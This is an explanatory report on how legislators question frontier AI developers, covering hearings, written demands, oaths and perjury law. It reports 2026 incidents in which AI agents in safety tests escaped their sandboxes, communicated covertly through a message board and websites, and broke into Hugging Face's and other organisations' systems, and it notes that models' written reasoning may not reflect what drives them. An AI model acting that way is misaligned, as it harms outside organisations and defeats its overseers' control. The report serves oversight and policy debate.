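# Sworn testimony from frontier AI developers to legislators: how it is requested, given, refused and used

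## What sworn testimony is and why AI developers are asked for it

Sworn testimony is what a witness tells a legislative body after swearing or affirming to tell the truth. Most of it is answers to questions from elected members. A witness who knowingly gives a false answer under oath about something material to the proceeding commits the crime of perjury. Since 2023, members of the US Congress, the New York City Council and the British House of Commons have questioned frontier AI developers, sometimes under oath but often not. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

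These appearances were occasional until July 2026, when AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during safety tests. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, running commands and using software. On 21 July, MeriTalk reported, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to keep them off the internet, and compromised some of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Chris Painter, president of the nonprofit evaluator METR, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, of which some 1,200 joined a shared message board and roughly 700 took part in the break-in (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet during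 cybersecurity tests and entered the real systems of three organisations. Meta later reported a breach too. The AI safety hearings of autumn 2026 grew out of these disclosures and the alarm in September when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of caring more about beating their rivals than about safety.

### Who holds a hearing and who sits as a witness

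At a hearing, a committee of elected legislators takes evidence from witnesses and questions them. *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026), from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, sorts US congressional hearings into four types. Legislative hearings gather information for a bill, which may not have been drafted yet. Oversight hearings review how the executive branch carries out policy, and confirmation hearings examine the president's nominees. Investigative hearings deal with alleged wrongdoing by officials, or by private parties whose conduct may call for a new law, and are the most likely to involve subpoenas and oaths.

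In practice the types overlap. When a Senate subcommittee met on 30 September 2026 to discuss rogue AI agents, its chair, Josh Hawley, was already investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that he repeatedly argued for a law that would make developers pay for harm their agents cause.

The chair of a US congressional committee, who comes from the majority party, controls its hearings. The ranking member, who is the senior member of the minority, has much less say. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings: Arranging Witnesses* (2026) describes a rule that lets minority senators on most committees call their own witnesses on at least one day of hearings, though they seldom invoke it formally because the two parties usually agree on the list. It is harder for the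 minority to get a hearing scheduled. In August 2026, 19 House members led by the Democrats Greg Casar and Delia Ramirez wrote to the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, asking for immediate hearings with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out that the decision was Johnson's. The positions reverse in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress.

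Almost anyone can be a witness, including officials, academics, executives, campaigners and private citizens. The chair usually invites each witness by letter. Senate witnesses normally file written testimony at least a day before the hearing and read out a short version there. Members then take turns asking questions. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings: Witness Testimony* (2026) notes that some committees limit each senator to five minutes per witness until every senator present has had a turn. Members can also send written questions with a reply date, either by letter or, after a hearing, for its record.

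Other legislatures work similarly. In the House of Commons, select committees do this work. They are cross-party groups that each examine a government department or a subject and publish reports. New York's city council also holds hearings and can issue subpoenas.

### How a hearing differs from a trial or a regulator's inquiry

A committee cannot convict anyone or award damages. The US Supreme Court held in 1957 that Congress is not "a law enforcement or trial agency" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual*, 2026). In *Trump v. Mazars USA, LLP* (2020), the court limited congressional subpoenas to those with a valid legislative purpose and ruled out their use for law enforcement.

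This limit is looser than it sounds. In the 1920s a Senate committee wanted testimony from the brother of an attorney general who had failed to prosecute certain people after the Teapot Dome affair, a bribery scandal over oil leases. A lower court thought the senators were putting the attorney general on trial. The Supreme Court disagreed in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). It held that Congress could legislate on how the Justice Department was run, and it presumed that the Senate's real aim was to legislate. By the same reasoning, a committee may examine a developer's misconduct in great detail as long as a law on the subject could follow. Several AI bills are already before Congress, so a developer would struggle to argue that no law could. Courts still object when a committee digs into private affairs unrelated to any legislative purpose.

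On 29 September 2026, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face break-in. The group alleges a violation of the state's computer-access law and wants an injunction barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. A judge can grant or refuse the injunction, and will decide on the claims the parties bring. Hawley's subcommittee, which took up the same incident the next day, could not order OpenAI to do anything. But it could ask a law professor whether existing negligence law reaches AI agents, ask a safety researcher whether anyone can still read a model's reasoning, and use their answers to draft a bill.

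A regulator, by contrast, enforces rules that a legislature has already made. It can often demand records as a matter of routine, and it may fine a company or keep a product off the market. Neither the United States nor Britain has set up such a regulator for frontier models, which is a large part of why the companies appear before committees.

### Willing or not, sworn or not, public or not

A headline like "Altman testifies before Congress" leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge the testimony, such as whether he came voluntarily, whether he was under oath, and whether the public could watch. These three facts vary independently, but news reports often conflate them.

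A subpoena is a legal order to attend or to hand over documents. Parliaments outside the United States usually call it a summons. Anyone who defies a lawful order of this kind risks contempt, which means both the offence and the legislature's finding that someone has committed it. A witness's appearance is compelled if the legislature has served a subpoena and voluntary if it has not, even if the witness came only because a subpoena was on its way.

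Four AI developers attended the New York City Council's hearing of 5 October 2026 voluntarily. Meta confirmed in late September that it would take part. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to its Speaker, Julie Menin (Ya Libnan, *AI researcher warns 'we are racing to build and grow our own adversary' in NYC hearing*, 2026). The council did subpoena SpaceXAI, but the company still stayed away that day (Stan, *'These firms owe it to the public'*, 2026).

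Chairs in Congress use the same pressure. In November 2026 three House chairs asked Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia to sit for questioning about AI chips reaching China, and gave him until eight the next evening to confirm "or a subpoena will be issued", in the words of the letter that The Vanguard USA's *House Chairs Set Nov. 13 Deadline for Huang, Nvidia Counsel* (2026) quotes. (Nvidia makes the chips on which developers train their models. It is not a frontier AI developer itself, but its case is a useful comparison.)

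Loose wording can also make an invitation sound like an order. In September 2026 a Commons committee announced that it was "inviting" four AI companies to give evidence (UK Parliament, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* reported that MPs had "summoned" them, then used "invited" one line later.

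Witnesses at congressional hearings do not always testify under oath. Most Senate committees rarely require an oath at legislative hearings, though it is more common at investigative and confirmation hearings. Many committees let the chair decide, and a few swear in every witness who testifies to matters of fact unless the committee waives the requirement.

Congressional hearings are open unless the committee closes them under its chamber's rules, but much of the questioning happens in private. In a transcribed interview, committee members or staff question someone in private and a court reporter takes down the answers. *Oversight Risks Behind Closed Doors* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes these interviews as formally voluntary and usually unsworn, and says committees may release as much of the transcript as they like. In a private briefing, a company meets legislators with no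 oath and usually no public record. Altman and Huang were due to have a meeting of roughly that kind in late July 2026 with Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, according to *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Testimony behind closed doors can also be sworn. On 1 December 2026, Huang answered House members' questions under oath for nearly 12 hours in a closed session, as WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reported. The chairs' letter had called the session a transcribed interview. The first accounts, which were scathing, came from the lawmakers who had questioned him. They said they planned to publish the transcript, but until they do, outsiders cannot check their version against his words. Two days after the closed session, Huang appeared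 before the Senate Banking Committee in public.

### Why legislators go to the companies

*McGrain* also contains the standard argument for questioning outsiders. A legislature cannot legislate wisely without information about the conditions it wants to change, and it must get the information it lacks from people who have it. For frontier AI, those people mostly work at the developers, which run the safety tests, keep the logs of what their agents did, and write the procedures for monitoring a test and shutting it down.

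Few laws require AI developers to show any of this to anyone. In August 2026, Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents* reported that the industry "has largely operated without new federal standards", and a bill to require independent security audits of the most powerful models had not moved forward. The White House describes its safety pledge as "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal objected at the September hearing that a company could simply stop being morally bound.

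Britain's official AI Security Institute evaluates models before release, but only if developers choose to hand them over. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged to MPs in October that it cannot block the release of a model it considers dangerous, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026).

The public therefore knows largely what the companies have decided to publish, which can be a good deal. When senators demanded more about the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI spokesperson answered, in a statement carried by Scripps News, that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. But Hawley had complained in a letter to Altman that OpenAI had "redacted many important details"; CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* quotes the letter. House members had a similar complaint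 about Anthropic, which by 10 August had "yet to release the relevant logs" of its own incidents.

Andy Kim, the ranking member on Hawley's subcommittee, raised the wider concern that nobody outside the companies knows how many such incidents there have been, because many may never become public. Nobody can test that directly, but one episode makes it more plausible. Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had also used a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites for unauthorised communication, which OpenAI's initial disclosure had not mentioned.

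Committees can also hear from witnesses outside the companies. Painter's figures came from METR, and former employees have testified at length. But METR works with the AI labs to study their models, so much of what it sees depends on their cooperation, and former employees know only what happened before they left. A committee has to ask the company for its documents and for information about recent events.

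A reporting law would change that. Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) noted that OpenAI itself urged Congress in September 2026 to adopt national requirements that include incident reporting. If Congress did, the government would have answers to many of the questions that members now ask witnesses before anyone called a hearing.

### Main occasions, May 2023 to December 2026

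- **16 May 2023:** Altman testifies to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee and welcomes regulation.
- **8 May 2025:** Altman tells the Senate Commerce Committee that making developers vet systems before release would be "disastrous", in a hearing transcribed by Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript: Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*.
- **10 August 2026:** House Democrats send written questions to OpenAI and Anthropic and ask the Speaker for hearings.
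- **9 September 2026:** Hawley sends OpenAI 16 written questions and a demand for documents, due by 1 October.
- **30 September 2026:** Hawley's subcommittee holds its hearing on rogue AI agents; Altman declines an invitation.
- **5 October 2026:** Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testify under oath to the New York City Council.
- **13 October 2026:** Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta give evidence to a Commons select committee.
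- **16 October 2026:** SpaceX testifies to the New York City Council after a subpoena, as CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (2026) reported.
- **1 December 2026:** Huang answers House members under oath in closed session; Nvidia's general counsel follows the next day.
- **3 December 2026:** Huang appears in public before the Senate Banking Committee, a hearing covered in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

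## Deciding what the testimony is for, and whether a hearing is the right means

A hearing is a slow way to get information. Each member has perhaps five or seven minutes for questions, the witness has had days to prepare, and any figure the witness does not remember has to wait for a written answer. Legislators have nonetheless used hearings with AI developers since 2023 to learn enough to write law, to hear what the industry was asking for, to get a promise or a disagreement on record, and to find out what happened in an incident. They pursued some of the same aims through private meetings and letters, often with the same companies, so the results can be compared.

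### Learning enough to write law: May 2023

Richard Blumenthal called the hearing of 16 May 2023 as chair of the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, on which Hawley was the ranking member. He opened it by playing a short speech in what sounded like his own voice, then said that voice-cloning software had produced the audio and ChatGPT had written the words. According to the printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he meant it to be the first in a series of hearings "intended to write the rules of AI". The witnesses were Altman, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer Christina Montgomery, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had long criticised the AI industry's claims. Blumenthal swore in all three, which he described as the committee's custom.

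In his opening statement, Altman asked for regulation and suggested that the government "might consider a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a certain capability level. He was firmer when questioned by Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, who compared AI with nuclear power, where a company needs a licence from a federal commission before it can build a plant. Altman agreed that AI tools needed licences too, and said OpenAI had been calling for this. He said OpenAI would be enthusiastic about a new agency, and that the agency should be able to take a licence away. Dick Durbin, the chair of the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming before senators to plead for regulation.

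On liability, the hearing produced something a drafter could use. Section 230, enacted in 1996, protects online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post, and senators of both parties regretted how it had worked out for social media. Altman told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming its protection and that AI needed a new approach. But when Graham asked whether a person harmed by the tool could sue, Altman first said this was beyond his legal expertise, and only later that companies should have clear responsibility. A law professor would have been a better person to ask. When Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee suggested SoundExchange, which collects royalties for musicians, as a model, Altman admitted he had never heard of it, and she told him to get back to her.

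Senators had found out some things for themselves. Amy Klobuchar reported that when ChatGPT was asked to draft a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, it directed voters to an invented address, 1234 Elm Street. But only OpenAI could answer some questions. Marcus pointed out that nobody outside the company knew what data it had used to train GPT-4, its latest model, and that the choice of data affects the system's biases. A sworn answer from Altman to the factual question of what data OpenAI used would have been worth having.

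Marcus also improved the questioning. Blumenthal had quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have meant its effect on jobs. Altman answered by talking about jobs. Marcus then pointed out that Altman had never told the senators his worst fear. Blumenthal invited a reply, and Altman said he feared that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world". Without an independent witness on the panel, the senators might well not have pursued the point.

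### Hearing what the industry wants: May 2025

Two years later, all the witnesses came from companies. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race" on 8 May 2025. The witnesses were Altman, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which supplies computing power for AI. The official transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), contains no oath before Altman begins to speak.

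By then Cruz had attacked European AI rules and the Biden administration's executive order on AI, and had promised a bill to create a "regulatory sandbox", which lets companies try out products under fewer rules. He also said many in the industry had "foolishly" supported government testing and guidance. Maria Cantwell, the ranking member, still wanted a role for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency.

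Altman now sounded much closer to Cruz. Lima-Strong reported that he repeatedly rejected specific proposals for regulation, including the duty to vet systems before release, which he called "disastrous". Asked about having NIST set standards, he said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He later said he favoured sensible regulation that would not slow companies down. The executives also asked for help with infrastructure, energy and training workers. They could have put all this in a letter, but a letter would not have let senators question them. After the hearing, nine senators sent Altman written questions, which the committee printed with his answers.

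The companies based their case for lighter rules on competition with China. Smith told the committee that the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely would win the race, and the executives warned that the US could fall behind without more investment. Altman said that the product had been a curiosity when he last visited and that more than 500 million people now used it each week.

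Sceptics can point to politics and money. Lima-Strong noted that this was the biggest congressional hearing on AI since Donald Trump's return to the White House, and that Trump had made it a priority to remove what he saw as barriers to AI. In 2023 Marcus had warned senators against relying on the companies' good intentions, because the sums at stake were enormous and "missions drift". The two hearings give this reading some support, since both times Altman's position was close to that of the chair who had called him, but they cannot show why he changed his mind.

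Another partial defence is that he was talking about different things. In 2023 he proposed licences only for models above a threshold, and a duty on all developers to vet all their systems would reach much further. But he had agreed with Graham that a company should need a licence and that an agency should be able to withdraw it. In practice, a company that must hold a licence before it releases a model needs approval before release.

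OpenAI's position has kept changing since. In June 2026, Stanciuc reported, Altman told Congress to fund AI testing rather than require approval of models. By September, according to Mother Jones, the company wanted "mandatory" national requirements. An executive's testimony about policy is good evidence of what the company wanted at the time, but rather weak evidence of what it will support when a bill comes up for a vote. An oath makes little difference here, since a view of what the law should be can hardly be perjury.

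### Getting promises and disagreements on record

Members also use hearings to press witnesses for commitments. In 2023 Senator Blackburn asked Altman to promise that OpenAI would not train its models on the copyrighted work of songwriters and artists, or use their voices and likenesses, without their consent. He replied that Jukebox, the OpenAI music generator she had mentioned, was a research release and not a product. He agreed that creators should control how others use their work and should benefit from it, and said that OpenAI was still asking artists what they wanted. Her time ran out a few exchanges later, and he had not made the promise. The exchange still has some use because anyone can now quote it, but it took up much of her seven minutes.

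Some answers that sound like promises only describe what a company is doing at the time. In May 2023, Altman told Hawley that OpenAI did not have an advertising-based business model and was not trying to get people to use ChatGPT more, but nothing in his answer bound OpenAI to stay that way. A senator who wanted a commitment would have had to ask for one with a date.

Hearings are better suited to showing that companies disagree. After Altman and Marcus both endorsed a new agency, Graham turned to Montgomery, who began to say she "would have some nuances". Graham kept interrupting until she answered that she did not think a new agency was needed. On licences, she conceded "some of them, potentially". IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, strictest for the riskiest uses, and no regulation of the technology itself. A senator who had met only Altman might have concluded that the industry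 wanted a licensing agency. Separate meetings with each company might have revealed the same split, but the public would not have seen it.

The make-up of the panel matters. The four executives on the 2025 panel had commercial ties to one another, and Su mentioned AMD's "deep partnerships" with both Microsoft and OpenAI. They also broadly agreed on the main question, whether government should take a hands-off approach.

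### Private meetings

Much of what developers tell legislators is said outside hearings. Blumenthal thanked the 2023 witnesses for having already met privately with senators to help guide the senators' work. That autumn Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine AI Insight Forums closed to the press and the public. Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg attended the first, in September, where senators had to hand in questions instead of asking them aloud.

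The argument for privacy is that people speak more frankly when nobody is filming. An executive may admit to uncertainty or criticise a rival, and a senator can ask an elementary question without appearing in a clip that evening. Schumer wanted that kind of discussion. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, objected to the Senate working out AI policy in private. Their group had been able to contribute to the May hearing without having a witness there, because Blumenthal put two of its letters and one of its reports into the printed record, where the report takes up more than 1,200 pages.

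The forums led to a 2024 report by the bipartisan group of senators behind them. It recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and safeguards, but Congress did little to follow it up, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell how much any particular company's remarks shaped the report.

Secrecy is harder to justify when the subject is a company's own failure. Stanciuc reported that Warner's spokesperson would not disclose the agenda of the senator's late-July meeting with Altman and Huang. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen argued that Congress should not let Altman leave Washington that week without pressing him. A senator may learn a lot from such a meeting, but colleagues learn nothing unless he tells them, and nobody can later compare the company's account with what it says elsewhere.

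Private access can also affect who gets a public hearing. Speaker Mike Johnson met Altman in June and called it a very good, productive meeting. Two months later, House Democrats sent Johnson their request for hearings.

### Finding out what happened: letters and documents

An inquiry into an incident usually starts from what the company has chosen to publish. In November 2025 the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) wrote to Amodei about a hacking campaign that Anthropic had disclosed two weeks earlier, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's AI against roughly 30 targets. The committee asked him to testify on 17 December alongside executives from Google Cloud and Quantum Xchange, according to the Washington Examiner's *House committee invites Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025). That case involved outsiders misusing a developer's product. In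 the summer of 2026, after the developers' own tests had gone wrong, several members of Congress turned to written questions.

| Date (2026) | From | To | Request | Reply due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August | 29 House Democrats | OpenAI | 23 questions and the incident logs | 24 August |
| 10 August | 22 House Democrats | Anthropic | 17 questions and the incident logs | 24 August |
| 2 September | Greg Casar | OpenAI and Anthropic | Full answers to the August questions | 15 September |
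| 9 September | Richard Blumenthal | OpenAI | Questions on earlier containment failures and limits on outside investigators | 24 September |
| 9 September | Josh Hawley | OpenAI | 16 questions and documents | 1 October |

Published counts of the August signatories differ, but the names on the letters show that 29 members signed at least one. All 29 signed the letter to OpenAI, and 22 of them also signed the one to Anthropic. Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) gave 29 for the OpenAI letter. Stanciuc's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) counted 51 signatures across the two letters, which the page's summary wrongly gave as 51 House Democrats. Casar's office announced in *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (2026) that he had led 21 members, a figure that leaves out Casar himself.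 Two of the members who wrote to the Speaker that day signed neither company letter.

The questions were far more detailed than a member could ask aloud or a chief executive could answer from memory. In the letter to OpenAI (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), members asked how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised boundary, and how many of those cases the company had disclosed to anyone. They wanted each case sorted by whether it happened in training, evaluation or everyday internal use. They also requested the exact task prompt and scoring incentives that OpenAI had given the agents.

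The companion letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar shows that well-briefed staff can ask a detailed technical question in writing. Anthropic had classed its three incidents as operational failures rather than alignment failures (failures to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend), on the grounds that the models wrongly believed their internet access was simulated. The published evidence for that belief appeared to be the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked, but Anthropic's own research had found that such reasoning often leaves out what drives a model's behaviour. The members therefore asked whether the company had tested the claim in any other way, such as by probing the model's internal activity or rerunning the tasks under changed conditions.

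Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline, and OpenAI a week late, on 31 August. In a follow-up on 2 September, Casar (2026) called OpenAI's response insufficient and complained that it had not released the logs. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that the company eventually provided some of them. OpenAI had mostly referred the members to existing material: a security conference presentation, a blog post, the independent assessments by METR and Redwood Research, and technical reports from two other companies. Casar listed nine points still open. OpenAI had not counted the times its models reached the internet without permission, though a footnote acknowledged earlier activity in May and June. It also had not named any law enforcement or government agency it had informed.

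Anthropic's reply gave Casar some facts he could use. The company dated the earliest incident to April and acknowledged that nobody had noticed for about three months. It had begun reviewing its test transcripts only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. But Casar (2026) wrote that Anthropic had failed to answer most of the questions fully, and that it had described follow-up experiments but said very little about their results. He added that both companies had ignored a question about whether they would commit to safeguards that guaranteed no recurrence, and whether they would keep pursuing AI that improves itself before such safeguards existed. Companies can ignore a question more easily in a written reply than in a hearing.

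Casar is not a neutral judge of these replies. AP reported in September that he would sponsor the House version of a bill to pause advanced AI development. But his office posted links to both replies beside his criticisms, so readers can compare them. As members of the minority, House Democrats could not back his letters with a subpoena, so a company that answers late or in part risks little for now beyond bad publicity.

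Hawley, a Republican subcommittee chair, asked in his letter why OpenAI had continued testing after seeing signs of rogue activity, and for an account of every incident since the company's founding in which its agents had compromised test environments or outside systems. He also demanded documents on its policies, its procedures and its handling of rogue AI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that he objected that outside investigators had been unable to query the internal model involved in 95% of the agents' attack activity. Blumenthal (2026) complained separately that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing and that its newest model was harder to audit than earlier ones. Blumenthal's deadline, reported by TechSpot, fell six days before the hearing on rogue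 agents, and Hawley's fell the day after it.

The same week, Senator Chris Van Hollen tried another approach and called on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they would need to assess the risks of OpenAI's models. Agency staff can examine logs that few legislators could interpret, without publishing them. But Congress then depends on the agencies to tell it what the logs contain.

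### Choosing the means, step by step

These cases suggest an order in which a committee might make its decision.

1. Work out who else knows. Senators can try a chatbot themselves, a law professor can explain liability, and METR has already published the number of agents involved in the break-in. Time with the company is better spent on what only the company knows.

2. If the answer is a number, a date or a text, ask for it in writing and request the documents behind it. The count of unauthorised actions, the task prompts and the logs all belong here. An oath adds little at this stage. It becomes useful later, when someone has to vouch that the documents are complete.

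3. Ask whether publishing the answer could hurt anyone. The House members asked OpenAI which previously unknown software flaws its models had found, and whether other users of that software were still exposed. A public answer about an unpatched flaw would help attackers, so the details should go to a closed session or to a government agency. Embarrassment to the company is not a good enough reason. Closing the door does not rule out an oath or a transcript either, as Huang's session of 1 December 2026 showed.

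4. Keep the oath for disputed facts that depend on what people knew and decided. Hawley accused OpenAI of knowing that its agents were misbehaving and letting the tests continue. METR's assessment did not establish when the company became aware. According to Casar's letters, an internal OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised communication by late May, and security systems raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July. Who saw those alerts, and who allowed the tests to go on? The best witness may be the manager who was on duty, and a chief executive may only be able to repeat what others told him.

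5. For policy views, an unsworn public hearing is enough, ideally with competing companies and at least one independent expert on the same panel. Commitments need publicity more than an oath. They should be short enough to accept or refuse in one sentence, and a letter afterwards can set the date by which the company must show that it has kept its word.

6. Send the letter first and leave time to read the reply. Hawley held his hearing on 30 September, without Altman, who had declined to come, and a day before OpenAI's documents were due. His subcommittee could still draw on METR's assessment, both companies' August replies and Casar's list of what OpenAI had left unanswered.

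## What the oath adds

Had Altman accepted Hawley's invitation for 30 September 2026, he would have spoken under oath only if Hawley had chosen to swear him in or the committee's rules had required it. Committees seldom swear in witnesses at legislative hearings, though many members have the power to. Under the U.S. Code's *Oaths to witnesses* (2024), the Speaker of the House, the president of the Senate and the chair of any committee can administer an oath, and so can any other member in a matter before their own chamber or one of its committees. Depositions, in which committee staff question a witness in private, are always sworn, as Bopp, Eyler and Richardson explain in *Trouble Ahead, Trouble Behind* (2015), but only some committees can take them.

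A committee chair can choose not to put a witness under oath. In the mid-2000s Senator Ted Stevens refused to swear in oil executives before senators asked about their ties to Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, according to MPR News' *Perjury and the U.S. Congress* (2010).

Readers can usually check quickly in the official transcript whether a witness took an oath. After introducing the witnesses and before any of them speaks, the chair asks them to stand and raise their right hands, reads the oath, and notes for the record that they said yes. Some printed records shorten this to a line such as "Witnesses sworn". News transcripts are less reliable because an outlet may start with the opening statements. The oath taken at the hearing generally doesn't cover answers to written questions, which arrive weeks later.

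### Perjury, false statements and obstruction

Perjury under section 1621 of the federal criminal code requires a witness under oath to wilfully make a false and material statement that he does not believe to be true. The wilfulness requirement excludes confusion, mistake and faulty memory. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) explains that a statement is material if it could influence the body that hears it, even if it fooled no one. One person's word against the defendant's is not enough to convict, so prosecutors need a second witness or independent evidence that supports the first. A witness who corrects himself immediately may show that he never meant to lie, but a later correction does not undo the crime. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

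Section 1001, on false statements, requires no oath. A prosecutor must prove that the defendant made a materially false statement "knowingly and willfully". The materiality test and the usual maximum sentence are the same as for perjury, but the two-witness rule does not apply. Deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge, so a chief executive who arranged to hear nothing about an escaped model and then told investigators that there had been no escape would risk conviction. Courts have also convicted corporations under section 1001, but rarely if ever for perjury. A company is liable for an employee's lie if the employee acted within his authority and at least partly for the company's benefit.

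For statements to Congress, section 1001 covers only administrative matters, such as procurement, and investigations or reviews that a committee, subcommittee, commission or office of Congress conducts under its authority. The Congressional Research Service's summary lists congressional hearings among the things covered, and prosecutors have applied the section to testimony at a Senate oversight hearing. But a hearing at which companies give their opinions on a future bill is not obviously an investigation or review, and a defence lawyer would argue that it isn't. At such a hearing, a lie might be a crime only if the witness is under oath.

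Section 1001 also punishes hiding a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", but prosecutors must show that the defendant had a legal duty to disclose it. In 2020 a federal appeals court threw out a concealment conviction against David Bowser, a former congressman's chief of staff, because he had no such duty when he responded to a voluntary request from congressional ethics investigators. The court upheld his convictions for false statements. A developer that leaves an incident out of a voluntary reply is therefore at much less legal risk than one that denies it.

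Section 1505, the obstruction statute, makes it a crime to "corruptly" impede, or try to impede, an inquiry by either house of Congress or one of its committees. "Corruptly" means with an improper purpose, and the statutory definition includes making a false or misleading statement and withholding or destroying documents. The section requires no oath and has no separate materiality test, and the usual maximum sentence is again five years. Because the definition covers misleading statements, prosecutors could in principle use it against an answer that was literally true, but they would still have to prove the improper purpose.

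These are federal crimes, and New York's City Council comes under state law. In New York, a witness who intentionally makes a false statement under oath that he does not believe commits at least third-degree perjury, a misdemeanour with a maximum of 364 days in jail, even if the statement was immaterial. If it was material and made in testimony, the crime is first-degree perjury, a felony with a maximum of seven years. The developers' witnesses on 5 October 2026 therefore faced a longer maximum sentence for a material lie than they would have before a Senate committee. Unlike federal perjury law, state law gives a defence to a witness who takes back a lie before it has substantially affected the proceeding and before it becomes clear that the lie will be exposed.

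The table applies these rules to five occasions on which AI companies or Nvidia have answered legislators. Where the answer is arguable or doubtful, no court has settled the question.

| Occasion | Oath | Perjury possible? | Section 1001? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, Senate Judiciary subcommittee, May 2023 | Yes | Yes | Arguable, since the stated aim was to write law |
| Altman, Senate Commerce Committee, May 2025 | None in the transcript | No | Arguable, for a similar reason |
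| OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to House Democrats, August 2026 | No | No | Doubtful, since the members wrote without a committee's authority |
| Four developers, New York City Council, October 2026 | Yes | Yes, under state law | No |
| Huang, closed House session, December 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the session was part of a committee's investigation |

### A true answer that misleads

Samuel Bronston was a film producer whose company had gone into bankruptcy. At a hearing where he was under oath, a creditor's lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had one. Bronston replied that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but he had also had a personal account in Switzerland for about five years. A jury convicted him of perjury.

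In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a unanimous US Supreme Court reversed a perjury conviction, holding that an answer that is literally true but does not respond to the question is not perjury, even if the witness means to mislead. The questioner has to notice the evasion and ask again. The Justice Department's *Perjury Cases*, part of a manual for prosecutors, explains that a jury therefore considers whether the witness believed his answer, not whether he hoped it would divert the questioner.

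Suppose a model from an invented developer, Larkfield AI, escaped its sandbox in June and entered a stranger's server. In October a senator asks the chief executive, under oath, whether any Larkfield model has ever escaped during a safety test. He answers, "We ran forty containment tests in March, and the sandbox held every time." If that is true, he has not committed perjury, even though most people in the room will take his answer to mean no.

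Suppose the senator asks again and this time he says "No". That is false and material to the hearing, and prosecutors can charge him if they can prove he knew about June. If he says "Not that I'm aware of", the answer is a lie only if somebody had told him, so the case depends on finding that person or the email. He might also say, "I wouldn't call it an escape." The senator never defined the word, and if an engineer had left an internet connection open by mistake, the witness may sincerely think nothing escaped.

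According to the Congressional Research Service, lower courts have held that a "fundamentally ambiguous" question cannot support a conviction, but that ordinary ambiguity does not protect a witness who understood the question and lied. The courts admit that the two kinds of ambiguity are hard to tell apart.

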